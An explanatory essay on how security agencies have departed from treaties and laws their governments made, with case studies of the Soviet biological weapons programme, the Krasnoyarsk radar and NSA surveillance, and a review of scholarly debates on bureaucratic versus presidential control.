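# Covert programmes by security agencies that depart from civilian agreements

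## How a security agency can depart from a civilian agreement

Intelligence services and armed forces have sometimes run secret programmes that broke, stretched or got around commitments their own governments had made. The Soviet Union expanded its work on germ weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. In the late 1990s the Pentagon built a small germ plant in Nevada, reportedly without telling the White House. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, collected the telephone records of millions of Americans under a secret interpretation of a statute. Heads of government approved some of these programmes but not others. That difference matters to anyone drafting a rule that security agencies must obey, whether on anthrax, missile defence or a pause on AI development (an agreed halt or limit on building more capable systems).

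A security agency is an intelligence service or military body, together with any contractors working under its direction. A civilian agreement is a treaty, law, executive order or declared policy made by the civilian authorities the agency answers to. These instruments differ in who can complain about a breach. A president can withdraw an executive order, but a treaty partner has a claim against the whole state, whichever office breached the treaty.

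A departure is unauthorised when an agency or its staff breach an agreement without the political leadership's approval. For example, a minister orders an army laboratory to destroy its nerve agent, but the laboratory's director hides two kilograms in a cold store and reports that all of it has been destroyed.

In an authorised departure, political leaders approve the breach or know of it, and hide it from other officials, other states or the public. For example, a prime minister might sign a ban on long-range missiles and then fund a secret plant to build them.

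Departure by interpretation is harder to spot because everyone involved may sincerely think they are following the rule. The agency considers its programme lawful under its own reading of the text, which others bound by the rule have not seen or do not share. For example, a law might forbid an agency to "collect" citizens' letters, and the agency's lawyers might conclude in a classified memo that a letter is not collected until somebody reads it.

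Real episodes do not always fit these categories neatly. Under Project SHAMROCK, the NSA took in virtually all cable traffic entering or leaving the United States for three decades, about 150,000 messages a month at the peak. After the programme came to light in the mid-1970s, Louis Tordella, the agency's longtime deputy director, admitted that he did not know whether anyone had ever briefed a president or an attorney general on it, according to the Cato Institute's *National Security and Double Government*, a review of the book of the same name. If Tordella could not say whether the programme had approval, an outsider is unlikely to find out. A leader may or may not have approved an agency's interpretation of an agreement, so classifying a departure as an interpretation shows how the agency justified it but not who knew about it.

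### Why delegation goes wrong in secret

Civilians set a goal, such as defending the country against anthrax or ending its production of anthrax, and delegate the work to an agency because they cannot run a laboratory themselves. The agency's staff then know more than the civilians about what the work involves, which results look promising and how much material is in the freezer. They also far outnumber the people sent to direct them. In 2004 the US Department of Defense and related agencies had 668,000 civilian employees, of whom 247 were political appointees, according to *National Security and Double Government* (Glennon 2014), the law article that preceded the book.

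Highway engineers also know more about their work than the cabinet does, but when a bridge contractor cuts corners, drivers, journalists, rival bidders and courts can all find out, and ministers hear of it without having to look. When a programme is secret, ministers lose those informants and rely mostly on the agency's own reports, whose writers usually have reasons to want the work to continue. Clayton's *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* quotes the political scientists Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, who wrote in 1972 that senior officials want their organisation to be healthy and that its health "depends on maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities". Closing a programme damages that health and may end the careers of the people who built it.

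The easiest way to protect a programme is to leave it out of the briefing, and an official can do this without wanting to defy anyone. Glennon recounts that a White House aide testified in 1975 that the White House "didn't know half the things" the intelligence agencies did that might be legally questionable. If officials were happy with a programme's results, the aide asked, "why take the risk that it might be turned off" by a president?

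Fear of blame also discourages presidents, as well as their staff, from giving up powers. James Jones, Barack Obama's first national security adviser, asked who would want to be the person who gave up a power three weeks before something happened.

Compartmentation, which limits knowledge of a programme to named people, widens the gap between what civilians know and what the agency's staff know. Even senior colleagues may not know of the programme. The practice has a sound purpose, since a spy in one office then learns little about the next. But an official who has not been told of a programme can deny in good faith that it exists, so even a sincere denial is weak evidence. Legislators' access is also limited. A former Senate staffer whom Glennon quotes said that members of Congress could read certain surveillance documents but could not bring staff, take notes or consult outside legal scholars.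 The Senate's second-ranking Democrat said "you can count on two hands" the people in Congress who really know about intelligence activities.

Leaders can also use a compartment to block scrutiny. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office opened an inquiry into whether department lawyers had acted improperly in approving warrantless surveillance. The inquiry stopped because its investigators could not get security clearances, and the attorney general testified that President George W. Bush had personally intervened to halt it. When investigators inside a government are denied access to a programme, the agency is therefore not necessarily responsible.

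Separate legal advice can keep government lawyers from checking each other's interpretation of a rule, much as compartmentation keeps officials from sharing facts. Outside secret work, opposing lawyers and judges eventually test a lawyer's reading of a statute. After the attacks of September 2001, a Justice Department lawyer wrote an opinion supporting a new NSA surveillance programme. According to Glennon, the NSA could not see that opinion. The agency's own lawyers also concluded that the programme was lawful, but apparently told the director so orally and put nothing in writing.

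Legislators who want to stop a programme usually try to cut its funding. A *Washington Post* investigation that Glennon cites found 46 federal departments and agencies engaged in classified national security work, supported by almost 2,000 private companies at more than 10,000 locations. Most of the budgets and staff numbers are secret, so a legislator who votes on a total cannot easily tell whether a cancelled project has continued under another heading.

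### Agencies or leaders

All of that explains how an agency could act alone, but how often agencies do so has been disputed for more than fifty years. The dispute directly affects how to interpret a case in which the president says that nobody told him.

Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, gave the classic account of agency influence in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He argued that policy results from the set routines of government organisations, which can only do quickly what they have already planned, and from bargaining among officials, who each argue from the position their job gives them. He thought the usual explanation of foreign policy, which treated the state as one person who lists the options, works out the consequences and picks the best, missed most of what happens.

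The Cuban missile crisis illustrates how armed services can depart from civilian wishes without anyone setting out to disobey. When President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered a limited air strike, the Air Force had no plan for one, only a plan for bombing Cuba ahead of an invasion. It therefore talked of some 500 sorties, although there were about 40 known missile sites. It had also classed the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee hitting them all, and the limited strike dropped out of contention in the first week. The following week, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. After Kennedy chose a naval blockade, he ordered the Navy to draw it in from 800 miles to 500, but Allison suggests that the ships did not move promptly. Meanwhile, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before the president knew of any contact with them.

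Glennon, a professor of international law at Tufts University and former legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, goes much further. He asks why Obama kept most of the Bush administration's security policies after campaigning against them. To explain this, he borrows from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, who wrote that Britain had "dignified" institutions for show and "efficient" ones that governed. Glennon argues that in the United States the president, Congress and the courts are the dignified institutions, while several hundred senior military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement officials make the real decisions on security. He calls these officials the Trumanite network, after Harry Truman, the president who did most to create the agencies they run.

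In Glennon's account, the officials are responding openly to incentives, not plotting, and they would obey a direct order to reverse course. Presidents hardly ever give such orders, because the officials draft most of what a president signs, and because a president who overruled them would be blamed for whatever happened next.

Glennon's evidence is mainly that policy stays the same from one president to the next, and presidents signed most of those policies. If the thesis is right, we should expect many authorised departures that began as an agency's idea. It gives less support to the idea that agencies break rules without the president's knowledge, although the 1975 testimony shows Glennon thinks that happens too.

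Soon after Allison's book appeared, Krasner (1972) disputed the bureaucratic account in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*. He called it misleading because it hides the president's power, dangerous because voters cannot punish leaders who control nothing, and compelling partly because it gives those leaders an excuse. Presidents choose the heads of agencies, decide whose advice they hear, and shape budgets. Officials also often fail to take the position their job predicts, as when the secretary of defence was among the doves in the missile crisis.

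Krasner also re-examined Allison's evidence. Allison had stressed a ten-day delay in October 1962 between the decision to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, which he blamed on a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force. Krasner attributed only five of those days to the quarrel and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. Kennedy himself made the largest choice of the crisis, which was to rule out both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy.

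Krasner wrote that leaders may find it useful to have people "think of them as ineffectual rather than evil". This makes covert programmes hard to study, because a leader who approved a breach and a leader who never heard of it will both deny knowing about it when it becomes public. In 2013 it emerged that the NSA had tapped the telephone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. Senior officials said Obama had not known, and Secretary of State John Kerry described some US surveillance as having run "on autopilot". The Cato Institute review reasonably observes both that officials would be expected to say this whether or not it was true, and that the claim is entirely plausible.

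Two of Krasner's concessions matter more for secret programmes than his main argument does. He accepts that agencies may set policy themselves when the president is not paying attention, and that even a president who gave the blockade of Cuba nearly all his time could not fully control how the Navy carried it out. Krasner blames leaders for their inattention, but this seems too harsh for a compartmented programme, because leaders cannot attend to a project that staff have not disclosed to them.

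Glennon's critics mostly accept the incentives he describes but dispute the outcome. In *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, Deeks (2017), a law professor at the University of Virginia, finds the theory "only partly correct", citing policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba that the White House led in reality as well as appearance. The Cato Institute review examines four of Obama's decisions on war and finds that security officials got their way in about half. They got the troop surge in Afghanistan and the expansion of drone strikes, but they generally opposed the intervention in Libya, and some had little enthusiasm for the campaign against Islamic State. Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, concludes that the bureaucracy is "neither all-powerful nor unaccountable".

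Bob points out in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy* that it is often hard to say which camp an official belongs to. Senior people in the Bush administration pressed CIA analysts for intelligence that would support a war in Iraq, so in that case political leaders were driving the agency. The diagnosis matters because a stronger president helps if unelected officials are the problem but makes things worse if presidents are.

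Events since 2025 support the view that leaders are in control, at least of who holds the jobs. *Double government* (Jönsson, 2025) reports that early in Donald Trump's second term the national security adviser sent around 160 National Security Council staff to other agencies, and that the White House fired the NSA's director and deputy director in April 2025. In 2017, Trump had kept roughly 50 of Obama's officials for continuity, according to Lawfare. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (Lewis, 2026) describes the same drive across the civil service, where 200,000 people left in eight months and a new job category could remove protection against dismissal from some 50,000 posts.

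A network that a president can clear out in weeks is weaker than Glennon supposed, but a new director does not automatically learn what is in every compartment. Lewis also notes that the administration replaced lawyers who would contest the president's view of the law with lawyers willing to find arguments for it. This gives a leader more control over the agencies and makes it easier for an agency to depart from an agreement through legal interpretation.

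### The Biological Weapons Convention and the means of checking

An agency's room to depart from an agreement depends on the wording of the rule and on who can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, leaves a great deal of room. Under Article I, each party undertakes never "to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". A second clause extends the ban to weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Article II gave parties nine months after entry into force to destroy what they had or turn it to peaceful use.

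The Biological Weapons Convention leaves an agency's lawyers much room to argue, because the legality of holding germs or toxins depends on purpose. The treaty sets no limit in grams and lists no forbidden species. A military laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, a mask or a detector, but the same culture violates the treaty if the aim is a weapon. Research is not among the banned acts. The exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins but not weapons, so a government that builds a germ bomb to study defences against it has to argue that the device was not "designed" for hostile use.

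The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the treaty's three depositary governments, the United States, Britain and Russia, each hold a veto. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure, and in 1991 they expanded the forms. A full return covers high-containment laboratories, national biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and past weapons work. Filing is voluntary in practice. Governments face no penalty for failing to file, and many have skipped years or never filed. No one is responsible for checking whether a return is complete.

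Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It can include inspections, declarations, on-site sensors, or national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception, used from outside without the other side's permission. The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences relied on national technical means, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. National technical means work well for monitoring a radar the size of an office block, but they are much less useful for determining whether a fermenter inside a building is making vaccine or a biological weapon.

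Security agencies operate national technical means and use them to monitor other countries, so these systems do not help a parliament find out what its own army is doing. For that, a country depends on courts, legislative committees, auditors and inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of US departments). Glennon rates the inspectors general poorly because they cannot overrule anyone and the post had been vacant for years in some of the largest departments.

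Six questions need answers before an episode can be classified and before anyone can judge what might have detected it. Who ordered the programme, and what is the evidence? Leaders and agencies both have motives to distort the answer. Who did not know about it? This may include ministers, allied governments or close colleagues. How long did the work last before anyone outside found out? What foreign or domestic monitoring existed at the time, and could it have detected this activity? Was the programme exposed by a defector, a leak, a court case, a satellite photograph or the agency's own confession? What happened afterwards to the people responsible, the programme and the rule it departed from?

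## Soviet breaches of the biological weapons and missile defence treaties

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the United States in May, and it broke both. Western governments had no senior witness from inside the biological weapons programme until 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention came into force. An American satellite found the radar that violated the ABM Treaty while it was still under construction.

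### The decision to expand

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme had stalled. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, gives two reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary, and the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had kept modern genetics out of Soviet science for decades. According to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, the military command considered closing it.

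The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov saved the programme. Ovchinnikov, one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), wanted state money for molecular biology, in which Soviet laboratories had fallen far behind. Several scientists told Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who published a history of the programme in 2012, that Ovchinnikov was not interested in weapons for their own sake. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. Smirnov, a military doctor who had directed the work since the 1950s, argued for it inside the General Staff.

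Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testified to Congress that the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a "massive expansion" of the programme at the end of 1971. Zilinskas dates the decision less precisely, to 1969–1971, and thinks the Politburo left the substance to the General Staff, as it did with most military questions. The decision papers remain secret, so both accounts rest largely on interviews. In both, the leadership gave its approval, so the departure was authorised even though the idea came from below. Glennon describes a similar arrangement in Washington, where officials draft decisions and presidents sign them.

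A few months later the Soviet government signed the convention. American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, according to slides Leitenberg prepared for CISSM, the University of Maryland security studies centre where he works.

### The false American programme

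KGB briefers told Soviet scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that they had to keep up. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, but two American agencies had been telling Soviet intelligence that it continued.

From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons research, to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the US was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg says that nobody supervised the operation and that other agencies did not know of it. The White House apparently did not know either. According to the CISSM slides, the FBI eventually described the operation to a group from the State Department, and one of those present alerted the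 National Security Council. The operation stopped in mid-1971.

Whether Moscow believed them is disputed, and Leitenberg has supported both views. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the 2012 history called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger claim by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, that the operation "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by the interviews, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

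These statements can be reconciled, since a false report could have enlarged the anthrax work without causing the wider breach. But the evidence that the false report had no effect is weak. Leitenberg found no mention of the operation in the Central Committee papers available to researchers, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision. None of the former insiders had heard of it either, but Zilinskas says that even Biopreparat scientists who were managers lacked the clearance to know how the top decisions were made.

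Moscow had other reasons to doubt Nixon. Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win funding, and Smirnov would have wanted to argue that the Americans had just moved the work into universities and companies. A Soviet health minister who toured former US germ-warfare buildings in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. The deception probably made it slightly easier for Smirnov and Ovchinnikov to win an argument they were already making.

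Soviet intelligence never found the American programme. Ken Alibek, who became first deputy chief of Biopreparat in 1988 and later defected to the United States, asked two intelligence generals in 1990 for the locations of new American facilities. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he recalls that some weeks later they named Plum Island, by then an animal quarantine centre, and a plant in Illinois that the Americans had abandoned in the 1950s.

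### Institutes and cover stories

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The Ministry of Defence ran institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk through the General Staff's 15th Directorate. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of livestock and crops, and the Ministry of Health contributed its own facilities. The fourth part of the programme was Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical agency and did make vaccines and antibiotics. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, put its staff at 25,000 and its budget at 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s.

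Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering to try to make plague, anthrax and other bacteria resistant to antibiotics. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, though its stockpile still held only older, unmodified strains. The programme relied less on stocks than on seven or eight plants that could start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. In peacetime such a plant would contain little evidence of weapons work, and Alibek told Foreign Ministry officials that the one at Omutninsk made pesticides.

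Managers used layers of cover stories to hide the programme's purpose from staff. They told most employees of a Biopreparat institute that it did civilian work, and those with more access that it did secret defensive work, which the convention allows. Only holders of an "F" clearance learned that the aim was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 people had this clearance, according to the CISSM slides. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but did not print the articles containing the ban.

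Vladimir Pasechnik, who took charge of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute in the 1970s, told Urban that he worked out the programme's aims from secret documents and learned only after he defected that the programme broke a treaty. Domaradskij was scornful of such claims and thought only a child could have failed to see what the work was for.

### Who knew in the Kremlin

The best evidence about the leadership comes from papers collected by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, and now held by the Hoover Institution at Stanford. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of several of them.

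Leitenberg found that by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the programme under the name "Special Problems". Negotiations on chemical weapons had raised the prospect of foreigners visiting Soviet sites, and the leaders planned to destroy the germ stockpiles within 18 months while keeping the rest of the programme. The Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989.

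In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution to 15 people. It proposed telling the West that the authorities were investigating a 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected on 10 January that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had had "no right to disclose" such information.

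On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest, saying that their governments knew of a large secret programme. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for military industry, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze about the protest on 15 May. The US secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with Shevardnadze on 17 May. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze answered that he "didn't think it could be so" but would check. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft what Shevardnadze would tell Baker on 1 August. The draft included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in a memoir and wrote that lying is "always unproductive".

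Alibek's account is kinder to Shevardnadze. He names only four leaders as fully informed: Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov. He says Shevardnadze was furious to learn of the programme from foreigners. Shevardnadze may have learned the details that way, but the archived papers show that he was taking part in the concealment by the summer of 1990 at the latest. The CISSM slides list the same four leaders and suggest that Shevardnadze had to press for more information to deal with Baker.

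Sources disagree about Gorbachev's role before the protest. Hoffman considers it unclear until Zaikov's letter of May 1990. Leitenberg writes that the Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme while denying it to President George Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Baker. According to Alibek, Gorbachev signed an order in 1988 for mobile production equipment so that the work could stay ahead of inspectors. All three accounts indicate that he knew by mid-May 1990, and Western leaders continued to hear denials for more than a year afterwards.

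### Karpov signs the reply

Biopreparat wrote most of the formal reply to London and Washington, which Alibek then delivered to Soviet officials for signature. In it, the Soviet Union claimed to comply with every clause of the convention, conceded that some of its research might look suspicious, and offered an exchange of visits. Kryuchkov, Yazov and others signed, but Shevardnadze resisted, and officials decided that Karpov's signature would be enough. According to Alibek, Karpov read the reply, said "I know that none of what's written here is true", and signed it. The reply went out on Foreign Ministry paper under Shevardnadze's name.

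Alibek is the only source for this scene, and his memory was not always good. He dates the Western protest to late 1989 and the draft reply to February 1990. A Soviet diplomat's notes from the ambassadors' visit in May contradict this. The CISSM slides also reject his story about arming SS-18 missiles with anthrax. But Karpov's resignation fits the January papers, in which he proposed a little candour and retreated within a day.

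The archive shows that the party leaders who approved or inherited the programme knew it existed and helped to hide it from other states, so it is hard to maintain that the Soviet military simply deceived the civilians. The military did try to deceive civilians below the leadership, though not always successfully. The Foreign Ministry chaired a commission that answered American complaints, but nobody had officially told its chairman or his staff that the programme existed. One department chief, Nikita Smidovich, replied "I'm not stupid" when a general and Alibek assured him that Omutninsk did harmless work.

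The agencies also misled leaders who already knew that the country was breaking the treaty. Hoffman describes Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev as a very selective history of the programme, and concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other, "including the president of the country". Gorbachev could know about the breach without knowing how much of the programme remained after his orders.

In the spring of 1990 Alibek drafted a decree under which Biopreparat would give up offensive work. Kryuchkov had already recommended closing the production lines, arguing that Pasechnik's defection had exposed them. The security agencies therefore did not all want the same thing. The decree came back from the Kremlin on 5 May with Alibek's paragraphs intact and an added instruction to keep all facilities ready for "further manufacture and development". Biopreparat's head, General Yuri Kalinin, remarked that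 "everyone gets to do what he wants to do". Alibek used the opening paragraph to order the destruction of a test chamber in Kazakhstan, while a colleague continued to authorise railway cars for mobile production.

### Sverdlovsk and Pasechnik

The first outside evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military base in Sverdlovsk, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt ran a short report that October. American analysts then went back through satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

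The CIA called its evidence circumstantial but compelling and asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine it, but he was not persuaded. Most of the testimony came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988, after Soviet scientists had presented autopsy data in the United States, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible", and he told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it.

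He changed his mind after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and when his team mapped where the victims had been, nearly all were in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. He published the finding in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths. Even then he estimated that a gram or less had been released, an amount small enough to have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds. So even for the best-documented event in the programme, the evidence established a leak from a military base but didn't settle whether the work there was illegal.

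In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* correctly accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme. It also accused Moscow of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, the "yellow rain" charge that later investigation failed to substantiate. The second accusation made Washington's case harder to believe, because sceptical readers had no way to tell which of the two was sound.

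Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, while abroad on business, and gave an inside account of Biopreparat's purpose, its size and the kinds of plague it was trying to engineer. The British and American governments kept this quiet. A former Bush administration official told Alibek that they feared weakening Gorbachev and damaging other arms negotiations, and expected private pressure to work. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when leaders or officials from the two countries pressed Moscow to close the programme, but they did not succeed. Alibek thinks the secrecy gave Biopreparat two more years of weapons research.

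### The visits and the closed laboratories

Biopreparat began preparing for inspectors before Pasechnik left. A task force with a budget equivalent to $400,000 drew up blueprints for an imaginary defensive plant to explain why Soviet laboratories needed such large high-containment areas. Staff memorised answers to likely questions. When Moscow agreed to reciprocal visits in late 1990, the commander of the 15th Directorate told Alibek to show visitors whatever he liked at Biopreparat, "but no foreigner is getting into our military sites".

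A delegation of fifteen Britons and Americans visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Alibek escorted them round the first two. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, and the institute directors had stocked up on vodka. At Obolensk, the centre for bacterial weapons, the British team leader unfolded a map and pointed to the building that held the newest explosive test chamber. His guide claimed to have lost a key, then said that the light bulb had burned out, and finally tried to grab the team leader's torch. The delegation left more suspicious than it had arrived.

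Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president after the Soviet collapse, had been party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. He told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right, and on 11 April he issued a decree committing Russia to the convention. In a May interview he complained that "some of our experts did everything possible to prevent me from learning the truth". He also said that when he first learned of the weapons work in Sverdlovsk, he went to the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, who telephoned the defence minister and ordered the production facilities scrapped. The military had moved them to another region instead.

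British and American ministers thought the armed forces had ignored the decree as well. On 24 August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the acting US secretary of state, wrote to their Russian counterpart that parts of the programme were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". Urban obtained the letter, which mentioned work on mass-producing a strain of plague resistant to 16 antibiotics. He also asked Russia's deputy foreign minister what Biopreparat was doing. The minister answered, "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

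Hurd and Eagleburger had intelligence sources, and more defectors had come out, so their charge deserves weight, but neither government published the evidence behind it. In a joint statement with Britain and the United States that September, Russia admitted to experimental production until March 1992. That was a month before the decree, so the admission doesn't cover the disputed period. Zilinskas says that the Defence Ministry undermined Yeltsin by keeping its institutes running and their work secret. This is good evidence that the ministry defied him over access, but weaker evidence that scientists were still making weapons. Leitenberg writes that nobody outside knows when, or whether, the programme definitively closed.

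Yeltsin did little to find out whether the military had stopped. He put General Anatoly Kuntsevich in charge of the commission that was to oversee the ban, then promised the British and Americans that he would dismiss Kuntsevich, Kalinin and two other officials, but dismissed none of them. At first he complained that his deputies were meeting obstruction, but by 1996, according to the CISSM slides, he was telling President Bill Clinton to stop raising the subject. If the military did carry on in the summer of 1992, it did so without authorisation, but by 1996, after many warnings, Yeltsin's ignorance was at least partly his own choice.

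The September 1992 statement had promised access to the military sites. Russian negotiators first demanded agreement on definitions and ground rules, and then asked to visit American medical research laboratories overseas, because the visits were supposed to be reciprocal. The talks ended in 1996 without a visit to the Defence Ministry's laboratories. Western aid programmes did open the Biopreparat and agriculture sites, where outsiders could see that civilian work had replaced the old research. The three main military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

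### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty was meant to stop either side from defending its whole territory against missiles. Large radars were the slowest part of such a defence to build, so the treaty restricted their location. Under Article VI(b), a new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar there could detect incoming missiles but was poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

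Soviet planners needed a radar to cover a gap in the north-east. Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air*, a Ukrainian account, says they considered Norilsk and Yakutsk, in the far north, which would have met the rule. But builders had been struggling since 1974 with a similar station at Pechora, in the Arctic, and the General Staff chose a site near Krasnoyarsk, far to the south. According to the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze later gave Baker much the same explanation, that the station was an early-warning radar built in the wrong place because that was convenient and cheaper.

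An American satellite photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983. Construction had been under way for several years, and US analysts thought planning must have begun at least five years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. That is slightly before the date in the Ukrainian account, in which officials approved the project in 1980. The press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* gives the dimensions as 479 by 288 feet. The radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed north-east across Soviet territory.

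The Soviet government said that the station tracked objects in space. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* explained that it faced the wrong way to be much use for that, but that its direction did close the gap in early warning. Americans disagreed about its military value. Some feared that it would direct a nationwide missile defence, while the CIA thought it "potentially quite vulnerable", according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). Many critics of the Reagan administration's arms policy agreed that the radar's location broke the treaty, whatever its military value.

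Soviet officials privately acknowledged that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. Katayev wrote in a reference note of 24 December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b). Eleven months later, six senior figures, including Zaikov, Yazov, Shevardnadze and the KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, signed a memorandum on how to bargain over it. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive) proposed a joint freeze on the Siberian radar and on American radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow said also broke the siting rule. Washington said the American radars were upgrades of existing stations. As a last resort, the memorandum proposed removing the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The Soviet authorities also let a group of Americans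 tour the unfinished building in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that this might have been a way of acknowledging a mistake without saying so.

Shevardnadze told Baker in September 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar station would be dismantled, and in October he told the Soviet parliament that a structure "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. He had signed the bargaining memorandum nearly two years earlier. It is less clear whether the political leadership understood the legal problem when the General Staff picked the site, so the original breach may have been the military's own, although the leaders approved the later denials.

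### Detection and proof

| | Germ-weapons programme | Krasnoyarsk radar |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | By the end of 1971 | About 1978–1980 |
| First outside evidence | Reports from Sverdlovsk, October 1979 | Satellite image, July 1983 |
| Strong proof of a breach | Pasechnik's testimony, from October 1989 | The same image |
| Admission | 1992 | October 1989 |
| Time from decision to proof | About 18 years | About 3 to 5 years |

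Most of the difference comes from what each treaty prohibited. A radar violated the ABM Treaty because of its location and orientation, both of which satellites can photograph. The violation could be established without evidence of what the General Staff intended to do with the radar, whereas a case under the Biological Weapons Convention depended on proving purpose.

Satellites were of some use against the germ programme. They recorded the roadblocks at Sverdlovsk, and Alibek assumed that the map the British visitor unfolded at Obolensk came from satellite photographs. But while the Americans and British could find a suspicious building, they needed a defector to tell them what it was for, and even with one they ended up arguing over a torch in a dark room. Even the radar, despite its size, had been under construction for several years before anyone in Washington noticed it.

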